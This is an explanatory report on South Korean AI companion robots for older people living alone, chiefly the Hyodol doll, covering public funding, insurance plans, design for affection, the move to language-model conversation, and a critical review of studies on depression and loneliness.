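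The scheme was cheap for the province, which paid a fifth of the cost, or 545,000 won for each selected person's device. But when the national money runs out, someone still has to pay for data and repairs. Panellists at the Seoul National University symposium complained that government pilots rarely last, and that many people stop using a service once they have to pay for it.

Ending a scheme may be harder with a companion robot than with a motion sensor, because users may regard the robot as family. Jin Deok-soon, a Seoul woman whose daughter had recently died, received a Hyodol doll for a three-month trial. By the end she could not bear to return it, she told the Korea Herald. The National Assembly researchers want national rules on who buys the devices and who pays the running costs, so that people can keep a device that has helped them. They also want schemes to plan for collecting unused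 devices and giving them to other people.

### How many robots are in use?

Hyodol's maker put the number of its dolls at more than 10,000 in September 2025 and more than 13,000 that December. By June 2026 its figure was about 14,500, according to an AFP report in Arab News. That figure includes dolls that individuals own, that local governments rent out and that nursing homes use.

A profile of the company's head in the newspaper Segye Ilbo that same month gives a very different figure of just over 500 dolls in 185 local governments. That can't be a national total, because South Jeolla alone planned to distribute 1,100. It would also mean fewer than three dolls per local government, whereas South Jeolla gave 50 to each city and county.

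The most likely explanation may be a misprint. Koreans usually write 14,500 as "1만4500", and the article's figure could be the result of dropping the first three characters. It could also count only a recent batch. Either way, 14,500 is a much better estimate. If nearly all of those dolls were in public schemes, there would be an average of about 78 per local government.

The figure of 14,500 dolls comes from the company and may include some that are broken or in a cupboard. Kim said that more than 93% of the dolls in South Jeolla were in use every day, but that rate may not hold elsewhere because some local governments don't check. The number in regular use is probably somewhat below 14,500.

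구 reports that 124 local governments use Chorong-i. Adding Hyodol's 185 gives 309, but South Korea has only about 240 local governments, including the provinces, so dozens must have both dolls. The National Assembly researchers' figure of 81 is lower, probably because it covers only schemes that local governments run on their own initiative. The makers' customers would also include places that got their dolls through national programmes or donations.

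Hyodol dolls are meant for older people who live alone. About 22% of older Koreans, more than 2 million people, lived alone in 2024, so 14,500 dolls could reach fewer than one in a hundred of them. Naver Cloud's CLOVA CareCall, an AI telephone service, calls people, chats with them and reports signs of trouble to local officials. By late 2025 it served 40,000 people through 150 organisations, about three times as many people as Hyodol did at the time. Ok Sang-hoon, who leads the service, told the symposium that his team chose the telephone because older people already know how to use one and nobody has to install anything.

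The Korea Innovation Foundation valued South Korea's care-robot market at 63.1 billion won (about $45 million) in 2021 and expects it to reach 235.6 billion won in 2027. The 2021 figure is well above METI's estimate of 2.2 billion yen for Japan that year. Japan had a much larger care system, so the two organisations almost certainly counted different things.

### The National Rehabilitation Center's physical robots

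The health ministry's National Rehabilitation Center runs the main research programme for robots that help with physical care. In May 2023 the programme's office invited bids for 14 projects, most of them lasting up to five years. The ceilings in 수요자중심돌봄로봇실증연구사업단's *2023년도 수요자 중심 돌봄로봇 및 서비스 실증 연구개발 사업 신규지원 대상과제 공고* (2023) add up to 22.2 billion won:

| Purpose | Projects | Most the state would pay |
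|---|---|---|
| Physical help: mobility, bathing, toileting, transfer, pressure sores, eating and wearable muscle support | 8 | 10.84 billion won |
| Test sites, safety and data standards, and studies of costs and benefits | 3 | 6.25 billion won |
| Monitoring in care homes and an AI health platform | 2 | 3.72 billion won |
| Communication robot for homes and hospitals | 1 | 1.39 billion won |

Only about 6% of the programme's money was for a communication robot. More than a quarter was for assessing whether care robots are safe, useful and worth the cost. Local governments have mostly not done this before buying dolls. But the whole programme averages roughly 4.4 billion won a year for the country, not much more than South Jeolla's entire budget for one kind of doll.

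Small companies have to cover at least 25% of their research costs, mid-sized companies 30% and large ones 50%, partly in cash. Universities and other non-profit bodies do not have to contribute. These terms are somewhat more generous to companies than those METI offers in Japan.

The center tests prototypes in three model homes, a single-patient hospital room and a bathing suite. Disabled people, older people and caregivers can stay there to try the equipment. Lee Jin-kyu, an engineer at the center, hopes the resulting data will help officials decide what public insurance should cover.

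By September 2026 the center was showing robots for moving around indoors, transfer, toileting, bathing and eating, according to *일상으로 들어오는 돌봄로봇…'2026 돌봄로봇 네트워크 포럼'* (이, 2026). The health and industry ministries now run the programme jointly and are still working to get the robots onto the market.

South Korea's care robots mainly lack buyers. Seong Ji-eun of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a state think tank, argues that the health ministry's research projects emphasize trials in real settings but have not led to widespread use. She wants the government to plan research, testing and public purchasing together. Song, who works at the center, recommends public support for rental and leasing so that users don't have to pay the full price at once.

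A city can use a grant to buy a few hundred robot dolls and hand them out within months. A transfer robot requires a care home with space, trained staff and money for maintenance, and care homes get no extra fee for using one. These differences probably help explain why local governments have bought so many companion robots, even though the national research programme gives priority to physical care.

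### The October 2026 road map

On 6 October 2026 the health ministry presented its AI road map for welfare and care to the cabinet. The main steps for care technology appear in 이 (2026), in *AI로 24시간 공백 없는 돌봄 구축…스마트 기저귀·낙상센서로 이상 징후 감지*:

| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Develop and test the system in 400 homes and 12 care facilities |
| From 2028 | Expand it, mainly through public care services |
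| Until 2029 | Increase research spending on AI and connected sensors for care |
| Until 2030 | Increase research spending on care robots and other AI that acts in the physical world |
| After 2030 | Add home robots that follow the user around, offer conversation, watch for danger and help manage health |

The system for private homes combines sensors with conversational AI. Home monitoring may currently take up to six hours without movement to identify an emergency. The ministry wants AI to detect trouble sooner by comparing a person's routine, health data and conversations with what is normal for them, and then to connect them with a suitable service. The ministry also plans to extend the system from older people to disabled people, and from homes to welfare and day-care centres, according to 신 (2026), in *AI가 24시간 돌본다"⋯복지ㆍ돌봄 대전환*.

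Night staff in care facilities now check every two hours whether residents are safe, asleep or in need of a clean diaper. Smart diapers and motion sensors would alert staff when a resident needs attention. 이데일리 reported that by June 2026 the ministry had already chosen People & Technology, a hospital-technology company, to lead a "smart welfare facility" project.

The home trials will take place in Seongnam, near Seoul, and in Mokpo and Yeongam in South Jeolla, according to Hwang. A consortium led by the internet company NHN will build the system and write its own conversational AI. DigitalToday lists 12 partners, including a security firm, Kakao's health company, a university institute and the two provincial governments. The makers of Hyodol, Chorong-i and Dasom are not among them. If the national system spreads, local governments may have to decide whether they still need the dolls they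 have been buying.

The trial, in 400 homes, is smaller than some schemes already running. South Jeolla's programme covered 1,100 people and Daejeon's covered 1,000. The trial is new in connecting many kinds of data to ordinary care services. A year of testing should show whether the equipment works and whether care workers find it useful. But real emergencies are rare, so the trial may record too few to show how many the system misses. The ministry nevertheless plans to begin expanding in 2028.

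The government intends to invest about 400 billion won, directly and indirectly, over five years. Not all of the money is for robots, because the road map also includes AI that advises people on benefits, finds households in crisis and automates at least half of routine welfare administration by 2028.

The government's draft budget for 2027 would cut a separate programme to support "age-tech", meaning technology for older people, by 34%, from 1.52 billion won in 2026 to 1 billion won. Both sums are tiny beside the headline figure of 400 billion won, but the cut suggests that manufacturers shouldn't count on receiving that larger sum soon.

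### Payment through insurance

The road map's most important financial promise may be its support for technologies that prove effective in trials. The ministry plans to list them faster as welfare equipment, take them into account in the fees for care facilities, or help people pay for them with vouchers. It has also promised a legal basis and an ethics guideline for AI in care.

Welfare equipment is the route most likely to suit companion robots. The National Health Insurance Service, which runs long-term care insurance, has already added conversational emotional-support devices and fall-alert systems to the list of equipment types on its own authority, according to 헤럴드경제. The certification a robot needs for insurance coverage is still in dispute.

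The insurer can also cover new products for a trial period, through a "preliminary benefit", before deciding on regular coverage. Song wants to extend this to expensive care robots. Park Sang-hee of the insurer's research institute also supports expansion, but told the Seoul symposium that the demand is in physically taxing areas such as muscle support, toileting and fall prevention. In an expert survey Park presented, the most urgent tasks included choosing which areas to concentrate on and running more tests in care facilities. Companion robots may therefore face competition for insurance money even though their category is now on the list.

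Insurance would give manufacturers a steadier market than one-off grants, and people could keep their devices after a local pilot ended. But users would have to pay part of the price. If the usual 15% share for home care applied, a 1.6 million won doll would cost most people 240,000 won, which could put off quite a few of those who now get one through a local scheme. The National Assembly researchers support using the welfare-equipment system, but want the government to consider fairness to existing products and the effect on the insurance fund before it adds any special fee or incentive.

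Insurance would also change who gets a robot. Local schemes often choose people for loneliness or depression, but someone who is very lonely and can still cook, wash and dress may not qualify for long-term care insurance. Vouchers with different eligibility rules could reach these people. Otherwise local governments would have to keep buying dolls for them.

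## How are companion robots designed to win affection?

Hyodol's maker wants users to become fond of the doll, partly to ease their loneliness and partly because people may take their medicine more reliably when a grandchild asks. The design is fairly simple, with a soft body, a child's voice, a few sensors and several thousand written lines. More recently, the company has added a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can hold open conversation. Japanese designers have tried other ways to win affection, and their best-known companion robot doesn't speak.

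### The doll's body and character

Hyodol is a stuffed doll about 50 cm tall. "Hyo" is the Korean word for filial piety, the duty to honour and look after one's parents. Heo's *Grandma, let's listen to music together* describes a boy, Hyodoli, who may wear overalls or a hat, and a girl, Hyosuni, who has pigtails and a floral dress. 구 describes the character as a seven-year-old. The doll calls its owner "Grandma" or "Grandpa", and by 2023 it could speak in five regional dialects, according to Aju Korea Daily.

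Hyodol's shape encourages people to pick it up. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* compares it to a Cabbage Patch doll and reports that some users came to see it as a grandchild. An 80-year-old recipient in Uijeongbu, north of Seoul, told local officials that holding the doll felt like holding a baby, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. Touch may matter most in advanced dementia. Caregivers interviewed for *Huggable integrated socially assistive robots* expected the doll's feel to draw in people at that stage, who rely more on their senses than on words.

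People also operate the doll by touch. The 2021 model had seven sensors on its head, neck, hands and feet, with a microphone in the chest and a motion detector above it. Stroking the head or back triggers a spoken reply. Users can also touch the ears and hands to choose songs, quizzes or exercises, according to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, so they don't have to learn a menu. Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, contrasts Hyodol, which speaks first, with AI speakers, which stay silent until someone gives a command.

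Presenting the robot as a child also helps hide its limits. Few people expect a seven-year-old to know much or follow every turn of a conversation, so a simple or slightly odd reply can pass as childish.

### From the wake-up call to bedtime

In *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*, the journalist Kim described the routine of Im Oksun, a 73-year-old living alone in the city of Asan, in 2021, when the Hyodol doll ran entirely on scripts. In the morning the doll asked whether she had slept well and suggested opening a window because the air was stuffy. After breakfast it reminded her to take her medicine and to hold its hand tightly when she had finished. When she squeezed its hand, it said, "Well done," and then reminded her that she was due at the senior centre at four.

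Family members or care workers enter these times in an app. Heo reports that the doll can handle more than 30 such events a day, including meals and hospital appointments. Squeezing the doll's hand confirms each dose, but not very reliably, because the sensor registers only that somebody squeezed it, and Im could do that without taking the pills.

Between reminders, the doll makes small talk and may say that it wants to eat sweet potatoes. It asks users to pat its head, hold its hand or share a snack, although it cannot eat, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). It also has songs, exercises, quizzes and religious readings. When Im feels low, she dances to its music.

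The doll plays a greeting when its motion detector senses someone coming home. Kim Ji-hee wanted it to feel like the "warmest welcome in the whole wide world", and it was one of the first scripts she wrote: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll then asks to come along next time. Many of the Korean American users took such greetings as a sign that the doll was smart, though they require only a motion detector and a recording.

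Newer dolls also ask every day about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep, and pass the answers to relatives and welfare centres. Users can start an open-ended conversation at any time. When Im can't sleep at night, she hugs the doll and pats it until she falls asleep. Other owners tuck theirs in under a blanket.

Chorong-i, a rival doll made by Mr. Mind, is similar but gives more household advice. Ahn So-hyun, a 72-year-old with very poor sight, told the Korea Herald that hers tells her to drink warm water, eat fish, check the gas and electricity, remember her keys and beware of phone scams. Much of this is what a daughter might say on the phone. Ahn's children cannot visit often, and she said the doll felt like family.

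### From affection to medicine

*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains how affection for the robot is supposed to improve health. The doll's grandchild character and the touching create closeness, so users answer it and go along with its suggestions. They then eat, take their medicine and exercise more regularly, and their mood improves.

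Jung and colleagues base this chain on behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression. Depressed people tend to withdraw and do less, so they have fewer experiences that might cheer them up, which deepens the depression. A therapist tries to break this cycle by helping the patient plan small activities and record what she did and how she felt. The patient does the activities even when she doesn't feel like it, in the hope that some of the pleasure will return.

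Hyodol's reminder roughly corresponds to the plan, its daily questions to the record, and its praise to the reward. But in therapy the patient helps choose activities that matter to her, whereas a relative or social worker fills in much of the doll's schedule. The therapist also finds out why the patient skipped an activity. And taking a blood-pressure pill is not an enjoyable activity that a depressed person has given up. The trip to the senior centre is a closer match, because Im will meet people there.

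The order of events is also less clear than the theory suggests, because the reminders may produce affection as much as they depend on it. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his 60s who lives alone in Seoul, told the Korea Herald that Hyodol's nagging annoyed him at first. He gradually began to get up earlier and go for walks, and now he takes the doll to the laundromat. The Korean American users said that reminders about meals and medicine made them feel "cared for". In Jung and colleagues' own data, greater improvement in depression was associated with more free chat, but not with exercises, songs or other content. Companionship alone could explain that pattern at least as well as behavioural activation.

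A user's affection for a companion doll gives influence to whoever writes its prompts. Someone who takes a pill to please the doll might agree to other things for the same reason. The linguistic study discussed below warns that closeness can make people "unusually receptive" to the doll's suggestions, and recommends prompts that are open about their purpose and easy to refuse.

### Letting the user give care

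Hyodol's makers also designed it to depend on its user. Kim Ji-hee's reason, as she told AFP in the report carried by The Star, was that many older Koreans spent their lives in gruelling work to provide for their families, and feel a "profound sense of emptiness" when nobody needs them any more. In Heo's interview, she called the relationship companionship "rather than one-sided care" and compared it to keeping a dog or growing plants. TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* describes the dolls as putting users in "caretaker" mode.

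Designing a doll to ask for affection makes some sense, because most care services treat an old person as someone who receives help, which can be humiliating. A doll that asks for a pat on the head briefly lets that person give care instead. Users do take on this role, knitting hats for their dolls, dressing them and worrying about whether they are cold.

Hyodol is a limited substitute for a dog. A dog needs feeding and gets its owner out of the house, where other people stop to talk. Hyodol has no real needs and only recites scripted requests, so its owner feels needed without much of the activity that caring for a dog involves. But neglecting the doll does no real harm, so it may suit someone too frail for a pet.

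Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026), in *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, studied Hyodol users who live alone. They found that mutual care was part of the bond, but that it could also bring anxiety, frustration and excessive dependence. The homecoming script shows how that might happen. A woman who hears that the doll waited for her all day and wanted to come too could feel guilty about going out, even though the reminders are supposed to encourage her to go. One user felt uneasy about leaving the doll at home because it seemed to want to come along. Researchers have treated that as a feeling she projected onto the doll, but if her doll used Kim Ji-hee's script, it had asked her to take it along.

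Hyodol also treats touch as a sign that the design works. *Warmth AIoT*, a page on its website, describes an old man in a cold house who patted his doll hundreds of times. Then his movement data stopped for a few days, and the company learned that he had died. The company asks on the page whether the doll gave him any warmth. The pats show that he used the doll often, but not whether it comforted him or whether he simply had nobody else to touch.

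### What Hyodol's language does

Jung and Kim (2026), in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, looked at the emotional language between Hyodol and its users. They describe three ways in which the doll's lines build a bond:

- **Greetings**, such as "I missed you", acknowledge the user and suggest that the relationship carried on while she was out.
- **Reminders phrased as concern** turn a task into an act of affection. The doll remarks that the user hasn't eaten yet and tells her not to forget her meal.
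- **Mirroring** reflects the user's mood back to her. If she is sad or tired, the doll says "I'm here with you" or tells her that it is all right to feel tired.

Most of the analysis concerns what users said about the doll in interviews. The seven users, five women and two men aged 69 to 80, lived alone and had used Hyodol for five to ten months. Each gave three interviews. Jung and Kim refer to their own data collection but credit the participant table and nearly all the quotations to a 2022 study by Song. Their main contribution is to reread Song's interviews as linguists, sorting the users' expressions under headings such as nostalgia, affection, dependence and trust.

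Several people disliked the idea at first. One of the two men felt "forlorn" when he first met the doll and found it childish and tedious, and the other called it "parrot-like". One woman "felt miserable". Others thought it cute or soft from the beginning. Both men later warmed to it, and bonds generally grew stronger after the first month.

Much of the users' affection for the doll came from memories. One user said its hair recalled the way a mother used to cut hair with scissors, and another saw her son's eyes in its face. A third woman's daughter had recorded a message for the doll to play, telling her to stay indoors in cold weather. After hearing it, the woman said the doll "looked really adorable to me". One night, when she was violently sick, she called for help by squeezing the doll's hand, as a worker had taught her, and a daughter rushed over. She trusted the doll after that, and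 later had it sit beside her at the studio where she had her memorial portrait made, the photograph that Koreans display at a funeral.

This is good evidence that some lonely people come to love the doll, and it gives a plausible account of how. It's much weaker evidence about the doll's language. Jung and Kim did not analyse recorded dialogue or count how often each kind of phrase occurred, so they cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the soft body or the emergency button. They also conclude that emotional language plays a critical role in reducing depression, which interviews with seven people cannot establish. The participants were chosen because they had no family nearby and no pets, which probably made them more likely than most people to become attached.

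In September 2023 Lee Ye-seul, the company's overseas marketing head, told Aju Korea Daily that the robots could ask questions and make small talk but were "unable to understand what humans say". Given when the interviews took place, the woman who posed with her doll for her memorial portrait was almost certainly attached to a machine that could not understand what she told it.

### Paro, Lovot and Pepper

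Paro, a robot that looks like a baby harp seal with white fur, does not speak. It responds to touch, light and sound by moving its head and flippers, blinking and crying. If someone strokes it after a particular movement, it makes that movement more often, so over time it behaves more as its owner likes. Its inventor, the engineer Takanori Shibata, had also tried a robotic cat, but people compared it with real cats and were disappointed. They are less likely to compare Paro with a real seal, because hardly anyone has held one.

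Paro leads users to believe that it is alive, or nearly so, and enjoys being held. Someone with dementia may believe this literally, while others may just enjoy acting as if it were true. Nothing in its design suggests that Paro understands conversation or knows who its owner is in any deep sense.

Lovot, from the Tokyo company Groove X, looks like an imaginary animal. It rolls on wheels, has a warm body and large animated eyes, and makes sounds instead of talking. It follows people around and raises its little arms until someone picks it up. It also recognises individuals and more often approaches those who treat it kindly. It does no chores, and Groove X doesn't claim that it does.

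Lovot encourages a more personal belief, that it wants its owner's attention and prefers its owner to other people. Like Hyodol, it gets affection by asking for it. But Lovot asks only through movement and sound, and its owner has to decide what the raised arms mean.

Pepper, which SoftBank introduced in 2014, is a white humanoid about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest. It talks, gestures and turns its face towards the speaker, and SoftBank promoted it as a robot that could read emotions. Its behaviour and marketing suggest that it understands what people say and how they feel, and some people respond as if it does. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* describes an earlier experiment in which adults met Pepper ten times over five weeks and disclosed more about themselves over time. However, a humanoid that looks people in the eye and then misunderstands a simple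 question is more disappointing than a robot seal that never seemed to understand speech.

Speech is probably the most important difference among these designs. Paro's cry has no definite meaning, so it can't be false, but a doll that says "I waited for you all day" after sitting on a shelf is saying something untrue. People dispute whether this deceives the user, but a designer who makes a robot talk has to decide what it will say about itself.

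One user's account of Dasom, the Korean robot with a screen, suggests that the family role isn't essential. Yoon Jae-duk, who has lived alone for 45 years, told the Korea Herald that his was "like another version of myself". He doesn't think of it as a grandchild or a pet. He values being able to tell it about his difficulties and get an answer.

### From scripts to open conversation

A scripted doll's software picks a suitable line when a set event occurs, such as the clock reaching eight or someone touching the doll's head. The 2021 Hyodol had about 7,000 dialogue scenarios. Writers could check every line in advance, and an official could in principle have read them all. But the doll repeated itself, and many of its replies had nothing to do with what the user had just said.

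Some makers saw repetition as an advantage. Bahk's *Local municipalities use AI robots to improve care for elderly* quotes an unnamed official at one Korean care-robot company as saying that older people preferred repeated activities to learning new things. The company had no plans to use deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. Jung and Kim also argue that familiar phrases give users a sense of stability. But users of the scripted Hyodol often complained that the robot couldn't keep up a natural conversation, and its maker chose to change it.

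When a doll uses a language model, software first turns the user's speech into text. The model then writes a reply, usually following instructions about the character it should play, and the doll speaks it aloud. Hyodol now uses ChatGPT alongside the scripts that Kim Ji-hee based on her interviews with older people. Combining the two makes sense, since scripts keep a medicine reminder the same every morning, while the model can vary its replies when a user talks about a dead husband.

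Lee, Baek and Park (2026), in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, studied how people use the upgraded Hyodol, a doll with a ChatGPT-type system. Welfare centres had given one each to four older adults, four middle-aged men and four people with disabilities, who could use it as they liked. The researchers collected 13,403 pieces of dialogue from them over about eight months in 2024.

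In the first two months, the older adults mostly gave Hyodol orders, such as to sing a song or turn up the volume. By months three and four, they were greeting the doll and asking whether it had slept well or eaten, the same questions it asks its users. In months five to seven, exchanges across the whole sample averaged 3.7 utterances in a row, and people began to ask how the doll was feeling. By the eighth month, it had become a routine part of the day.

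The older adults hardly used the model's wide knowledge. Lee and colleagues sorted their dialogue into ten categories:

| What older adults talked about | Share |
|---|---|
| Their feelings | 29.0% |
| Daily activities | 15.1% |
| Requests for entertainment | 14.8% |
| Meals | 12.8% |
| General information | 0.2% |

The remaining entries fell into other categories, such as greetings and health. Only five of the 2,057 entries were requests for general information. A language model presumably benefited these users by making the doll's answers relevant to what they had said.

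Lee and colleagues chose people who already talked to the doll regularly, so the study can't show how a typical recipient behaves. Even among these regular users, the two older women averaged 1,476 exchanges each and the two older men about 290. With only two women and two men, the difference could be chance, although both men in Song's interviews were also slow to take to the doll. Its design as a pigtailed grandchild may appeal to fewer men than women.

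Users still wanted a doll that remembered earlier conversations and important events in their lives. A language model starts each conversation afresh unless the maker stores what the user said before and supplies it again, so a doll that remembers more requires the maker to keep more data about its owner. Hyodol has already patented methods for sorting users into types based on their voice data and recommending content to each type. The doll may not use these methods, but patenting them indicates the direction of the company's plans.

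The company also can't review every reply beforehand when conversation is open-ended. The middle-aged men in the study asked Hyodol for money, suggested smoking together and told it to find them a girlfriend. A scripted doll would have missed the point or changed the subject, but a language model will produce some relevant answer in the voice of a seven-year-old.

When Jin Deok-soon, whose daughter had recently died, shares her sorrows with her Hyodol companion robot, it replies, "Grandmother, your heart must hurt a lot," tells her that she must live and promises to help. This is quite a good reply to a bereaved mother. The Korea Herald did not specify whether a person or a model wrote the lines. If they were scripted, someone at the company would have considered them before she heard them.

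### What limits do the makers disclose?

The limits Hyodol has described publicly mostly concern data. Kim Ji-hee told AFP that the company uses voice recordings only internally, to train the chatbot, and that users consent before it shares certain health information with welfare workers. AFP's report mentions no filter on what the doll may say.

OpenAI designs ChatGPT's safety training for a very broad public, and Hyodol may well add restrictions of its own. But the average Hyodol user was 82 in 2023, and some have dementia. An answer that is harmless from a chatbot on a laptop, such as a confident guess about a sore chest, could carry more weight with someone who hears it from a robot they love like a grandchild.

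Users also can't easily make the doll less affectionate. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study wanted to control how often it spoke, how insistent its notifications were and how emotional it sounded, none of which a volume control can change. A setting that kept the medicine reminders but dropped lines like "I waited for you all day" would suit people who want the help but not a doll that acts like a grandchild. It would also let researchers test whether the reminders work as well without the affection.

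## Do the robots help older people and care workers?

Older people who live with a companion robot usually report less depression and loneliness after a few weeks or months. Most studies have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the robot. Trials with a comparison group mostly found modest benefits, and the evidence is better for loneliness and agitation than for depression. Care workers seem to gain from bed sensors and similar equipment, but a companion robot can easily add to their work.

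### The six-month Hyodol study

In a study published in December 2025, Jung and colleagues followed 278 Hyodol users in rural areas and other places with few doctors. The users were 81 years old on average, 88.5% were women and 93% lived alone. Half had no formal schooling. The users answered one set of questionnaires as they started using the doll, between December 2023 and March 2024, and another between July and November 2024.

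The main questionnaire was the GDS-S, the short form of the Geriatric Depression Scale. It has 15 yes-or-no questions, and people score one point for each answer that suggests depression. Jung and colleagues treated a score of 10 or more as a sign of high risk of depression, though not as a diagnosis. A second depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms.

| Measure | Start | About six months later | Effect size |
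|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms, GDS-S (0–15) | 6.69 | 5.05 | 0.41 |
| Users at high risk on the GDS-S | 92 (33%) | 51 (18%) | – |
| Depressive symptoms, PHQ-9 (0–27) | 4.87 | 3.77 | 0.22 |
| Loneliness, UCLA scale (20–80) | 44.0 | 41.3 | 0.29 |
| Taking medicine as prescribed (0–20, higher is better) | 11.2 | 12.2 | 0.34 |

The effect sizes express each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. All the changes were statistically significant, and users rated their satisfaction with the doll 3.16 out of 4. The paper's text is a more reliable source for these results than its main table, where the follow-up column repeats the first survey's standard deviations instead of giving the new averages.

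The number of users at high risk fell by 41, or 45%, but some people got worse. The paper gives an odds ratio of 3.16, which for this kind of test is the number who left the high-risk group divided by the number who joined it. With a net fall of 41, that means 60 people left and 19 joined. The threshold also makes some small changes look important, since a woman whose score falls from 10 to 9 is no longer at high risk but may feel much the same.

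The average improvement on the GDS-S was 1.64 points. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) cites a minimal detectable change of about 1.95 points. This is roughly how much one person's score must change before the difference is likely to be more than random measurement error, by a lenient standard of 67% confidence. A smaller average change across 278 people can still be real, but a nurse who saw one user's score drop by a point or two couldn't be confident that the user had changed at all.

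### What else could explain the improvement?

The study was single-arm, meaning that it measured one group before and after, with no comparison group. Participants also started receiving home care services at about the same time as they got the talking doll. They had video interviews with psychological researchers, who assessed and counselled them, and some had a second interview with a psychiatrist who specialises in old age. The home visits, the counselling and the doll could each have made someone living alone in a village feel better. The package may well have worked, but the study can't show how much the doll contributed.

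The change of season is another problem, because users answered the first questionnaires in winter and the second in summer or autumn, when it is easier to get out and see people. A comparison group surveyed in the same months would have shown how much mood improves by November without a robot.

Jung and colleagues also chose the participants after the dolls were already in their homes, and included only people who agreed to remote mental health care. Users who had returned the doll or lost interest in it were probably less likely to be included. Local schemes often pick people because they are depressed or withdrawn. If a welfare worker chooses someone at a particularly bad time, that person's score will tend to improve later whatever help they receive, because bad times often pass (regression to the mean).

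When a user had completed only one of the two surveys, the researchers cautiously assumed that nothing had changed, which makes the average improvement smaller. They describe the findings as preliminary and call for a randomised trial.

The study was part of a project supported by Hyodol's maker and a government grant, and the researchers' hospital works with the company. The researchers state that this did not influence the study and that none of them has a financial stake. Hyodol's own list of research includes earlier papers, from 2019 and 2020, co-written by Kim Jihee of Studio Cross Culture, the company's former name.

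#### The 14 people with a diagnosis

During the video interviews, clinicians diagnosed significant depressive symptoms in 14 users. Their average GDS-S score fell from 9.32 to 8.14, while their PHQ-9 score rose from 5.12 to 6.86. Neither difference was statistically significant, and their loneliness barely changed.

The results don't show whether the doll helps people with more serious depression, who most need treatment. Fourteen people are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and their 1.18-point fall on the GDS-S isn't very different from the 1.64 points in the whole sample. The two depression scales moved in opposite directions, as often happens through random variation in such a small group. Jung and colleagues suggest that the doll suits mild or early symptoms better, and that people with moderate or severe depression may need medication or other care as well.

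#### Does talking to the doll make people better?

Jung and colleagues had usage records for 170 people, and compared how often each of them started a free conversation with the doll:

| How often the user started a chat | People | Average fall in GDS-S |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 22 | 1.03 points |
| About average | 127 | 2.24 points |
| Very often | 21 | 4.74 points |

The greater improvement among people who talked more to the doll could mean that talking to it helps, but no one assigned how much each person talked, so other factors could explain it. A woman whose mood is lifting because her hip has healed will probably talk more, both to the doll and to her neighbours. Good hearing or a sociable temperament could make someone both more talkative and quicker to recover. The most talkative users may also have started with worse scores, which would have given them more room to improve.

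The link is also fairly weak statistically. Chat frequency accounted for about 3% of the variation in how much people improved, after the analysis adjusted for other differences. It was the only one of several kinds of use with a significant link to improvement, and when researchers test several, one can appear significant by chance.

The paper doesn't discuss the gap in these figures between people with chat records and people without. The 170 people with chat records improved by about 2.4 points on average. Since the average for all 278 was 1.64, the other 108 must have improved by only about half a point on average. Some of them may have missed a survey and been counted as unchanged, and others may hardly have used the doll. If most of them hardly used it, the gap would be mildly encouraging for Hyodol, but this would again be a comparison between people who chose to use a doll and people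 who didn't.

A better test would randomly give some users a doll with open conversation and others the same doll without it. The maker could do this with a software setting.

### Do the benefits last?

Earlier Hyodol studies also found improvements, but in one of them the gains were short-lived. Lee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Socially Assistive Humanoid Robots*, followed 180 isolated older Koreans on low incomes. Depressive symptoms and health-related quality of life had improved three months after people got the doll, but this did not last to six months. The researchers called the doll's effects on both "limited", although ten users in a focus group valued its company, especially during the pandemic.

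One obvious explanation is that the novelty wore off after a few weeks, since a scripted doll soon starts to repeat itself. Another is that the study took place during the pandemic, when months of confinement could have worn people down whether or not they had a doll. *Impact of Socially Assistive Robots on Geriatric Depression* (2025) compared users before and during the pandemic, 188 people in all. According to Jung and colleagues' summary, depression fell less during the pandemic, possibly because of the extra strain.

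Jung and colleagues' users were still doing better at six months. They had a newer doll and more professional support, and the season had changed from winter to summer. With only one follow-up, the study can't show whether their improvement was still growing or had already started to shrink.

Other Korean studies were too short to show whether benefits last, or had the same seasonal problem. The Korea Times (2022) reported that a team under Cho Hee-sook at Kangwon National University studied 42 users in the city of Chuncheon for six months from December 2018, so that study also ran from winter into the warmer months. *The effect of intervention using an emotional recognition coaching companion robot* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes a study at Naju National Hospital that gave robots to 186 people who were depressed or isolated. After three months, participants reported less depression,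 less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, but no significant change in resilience or satisfaction with life. Lee, Nam and colleagues also found improvements at three months, but those later disappeared.

The fall in suicidal thoughts would be very important if the robot caused it, but this study also had no comparison group, and the participants were already receiving welfare services for depression or isolation.

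### Hyodol trials with a comparison group

The Kangwon team later ran a six-week trial with 69 people whose memory or thinking had declined. Some used Hyodol at home and others did not. The researchers split them into groups with very mild, mild and moderate impairment, and measured depression, cognitive function and how healthy people felt. Two results favoured the doll. The averages appear in *Effects of companion robots for socially isolated older adults*, a set of symposium papers:

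| Group and measure | With Hyodol | Without Hyodol |
|---|---|---|
| Very mild impairment: depression (lower is better) | 4.67 → 2.78 | 1.71 → 2.86 |
| Mild impairment: cognitive function (higher is better) | 15.33 → 17.50 | 18.53 → 19.53 |

The depression result comes from a study of nine people with dolls and 21 without. The nine started with much higher depression scores, so they had more room to improve than the others, whose scores could hardly go lower. After six weeks, the two groups had nearly the same score. The reported significance level also matches a before-and-after test on the nine users alone, so the test seems not to have included the comparison group.

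Among people with mild impairment, those without the doll also improved, by one point compared with 2.17 points for those with it. People often do better on a memory test the second time because they have seen it before. The group with moderate impairment showed no significant gains. Three groups and three outcomes gave nine chances to find a significant gain. Two were found, both in very small groups, so the evidence is weak.

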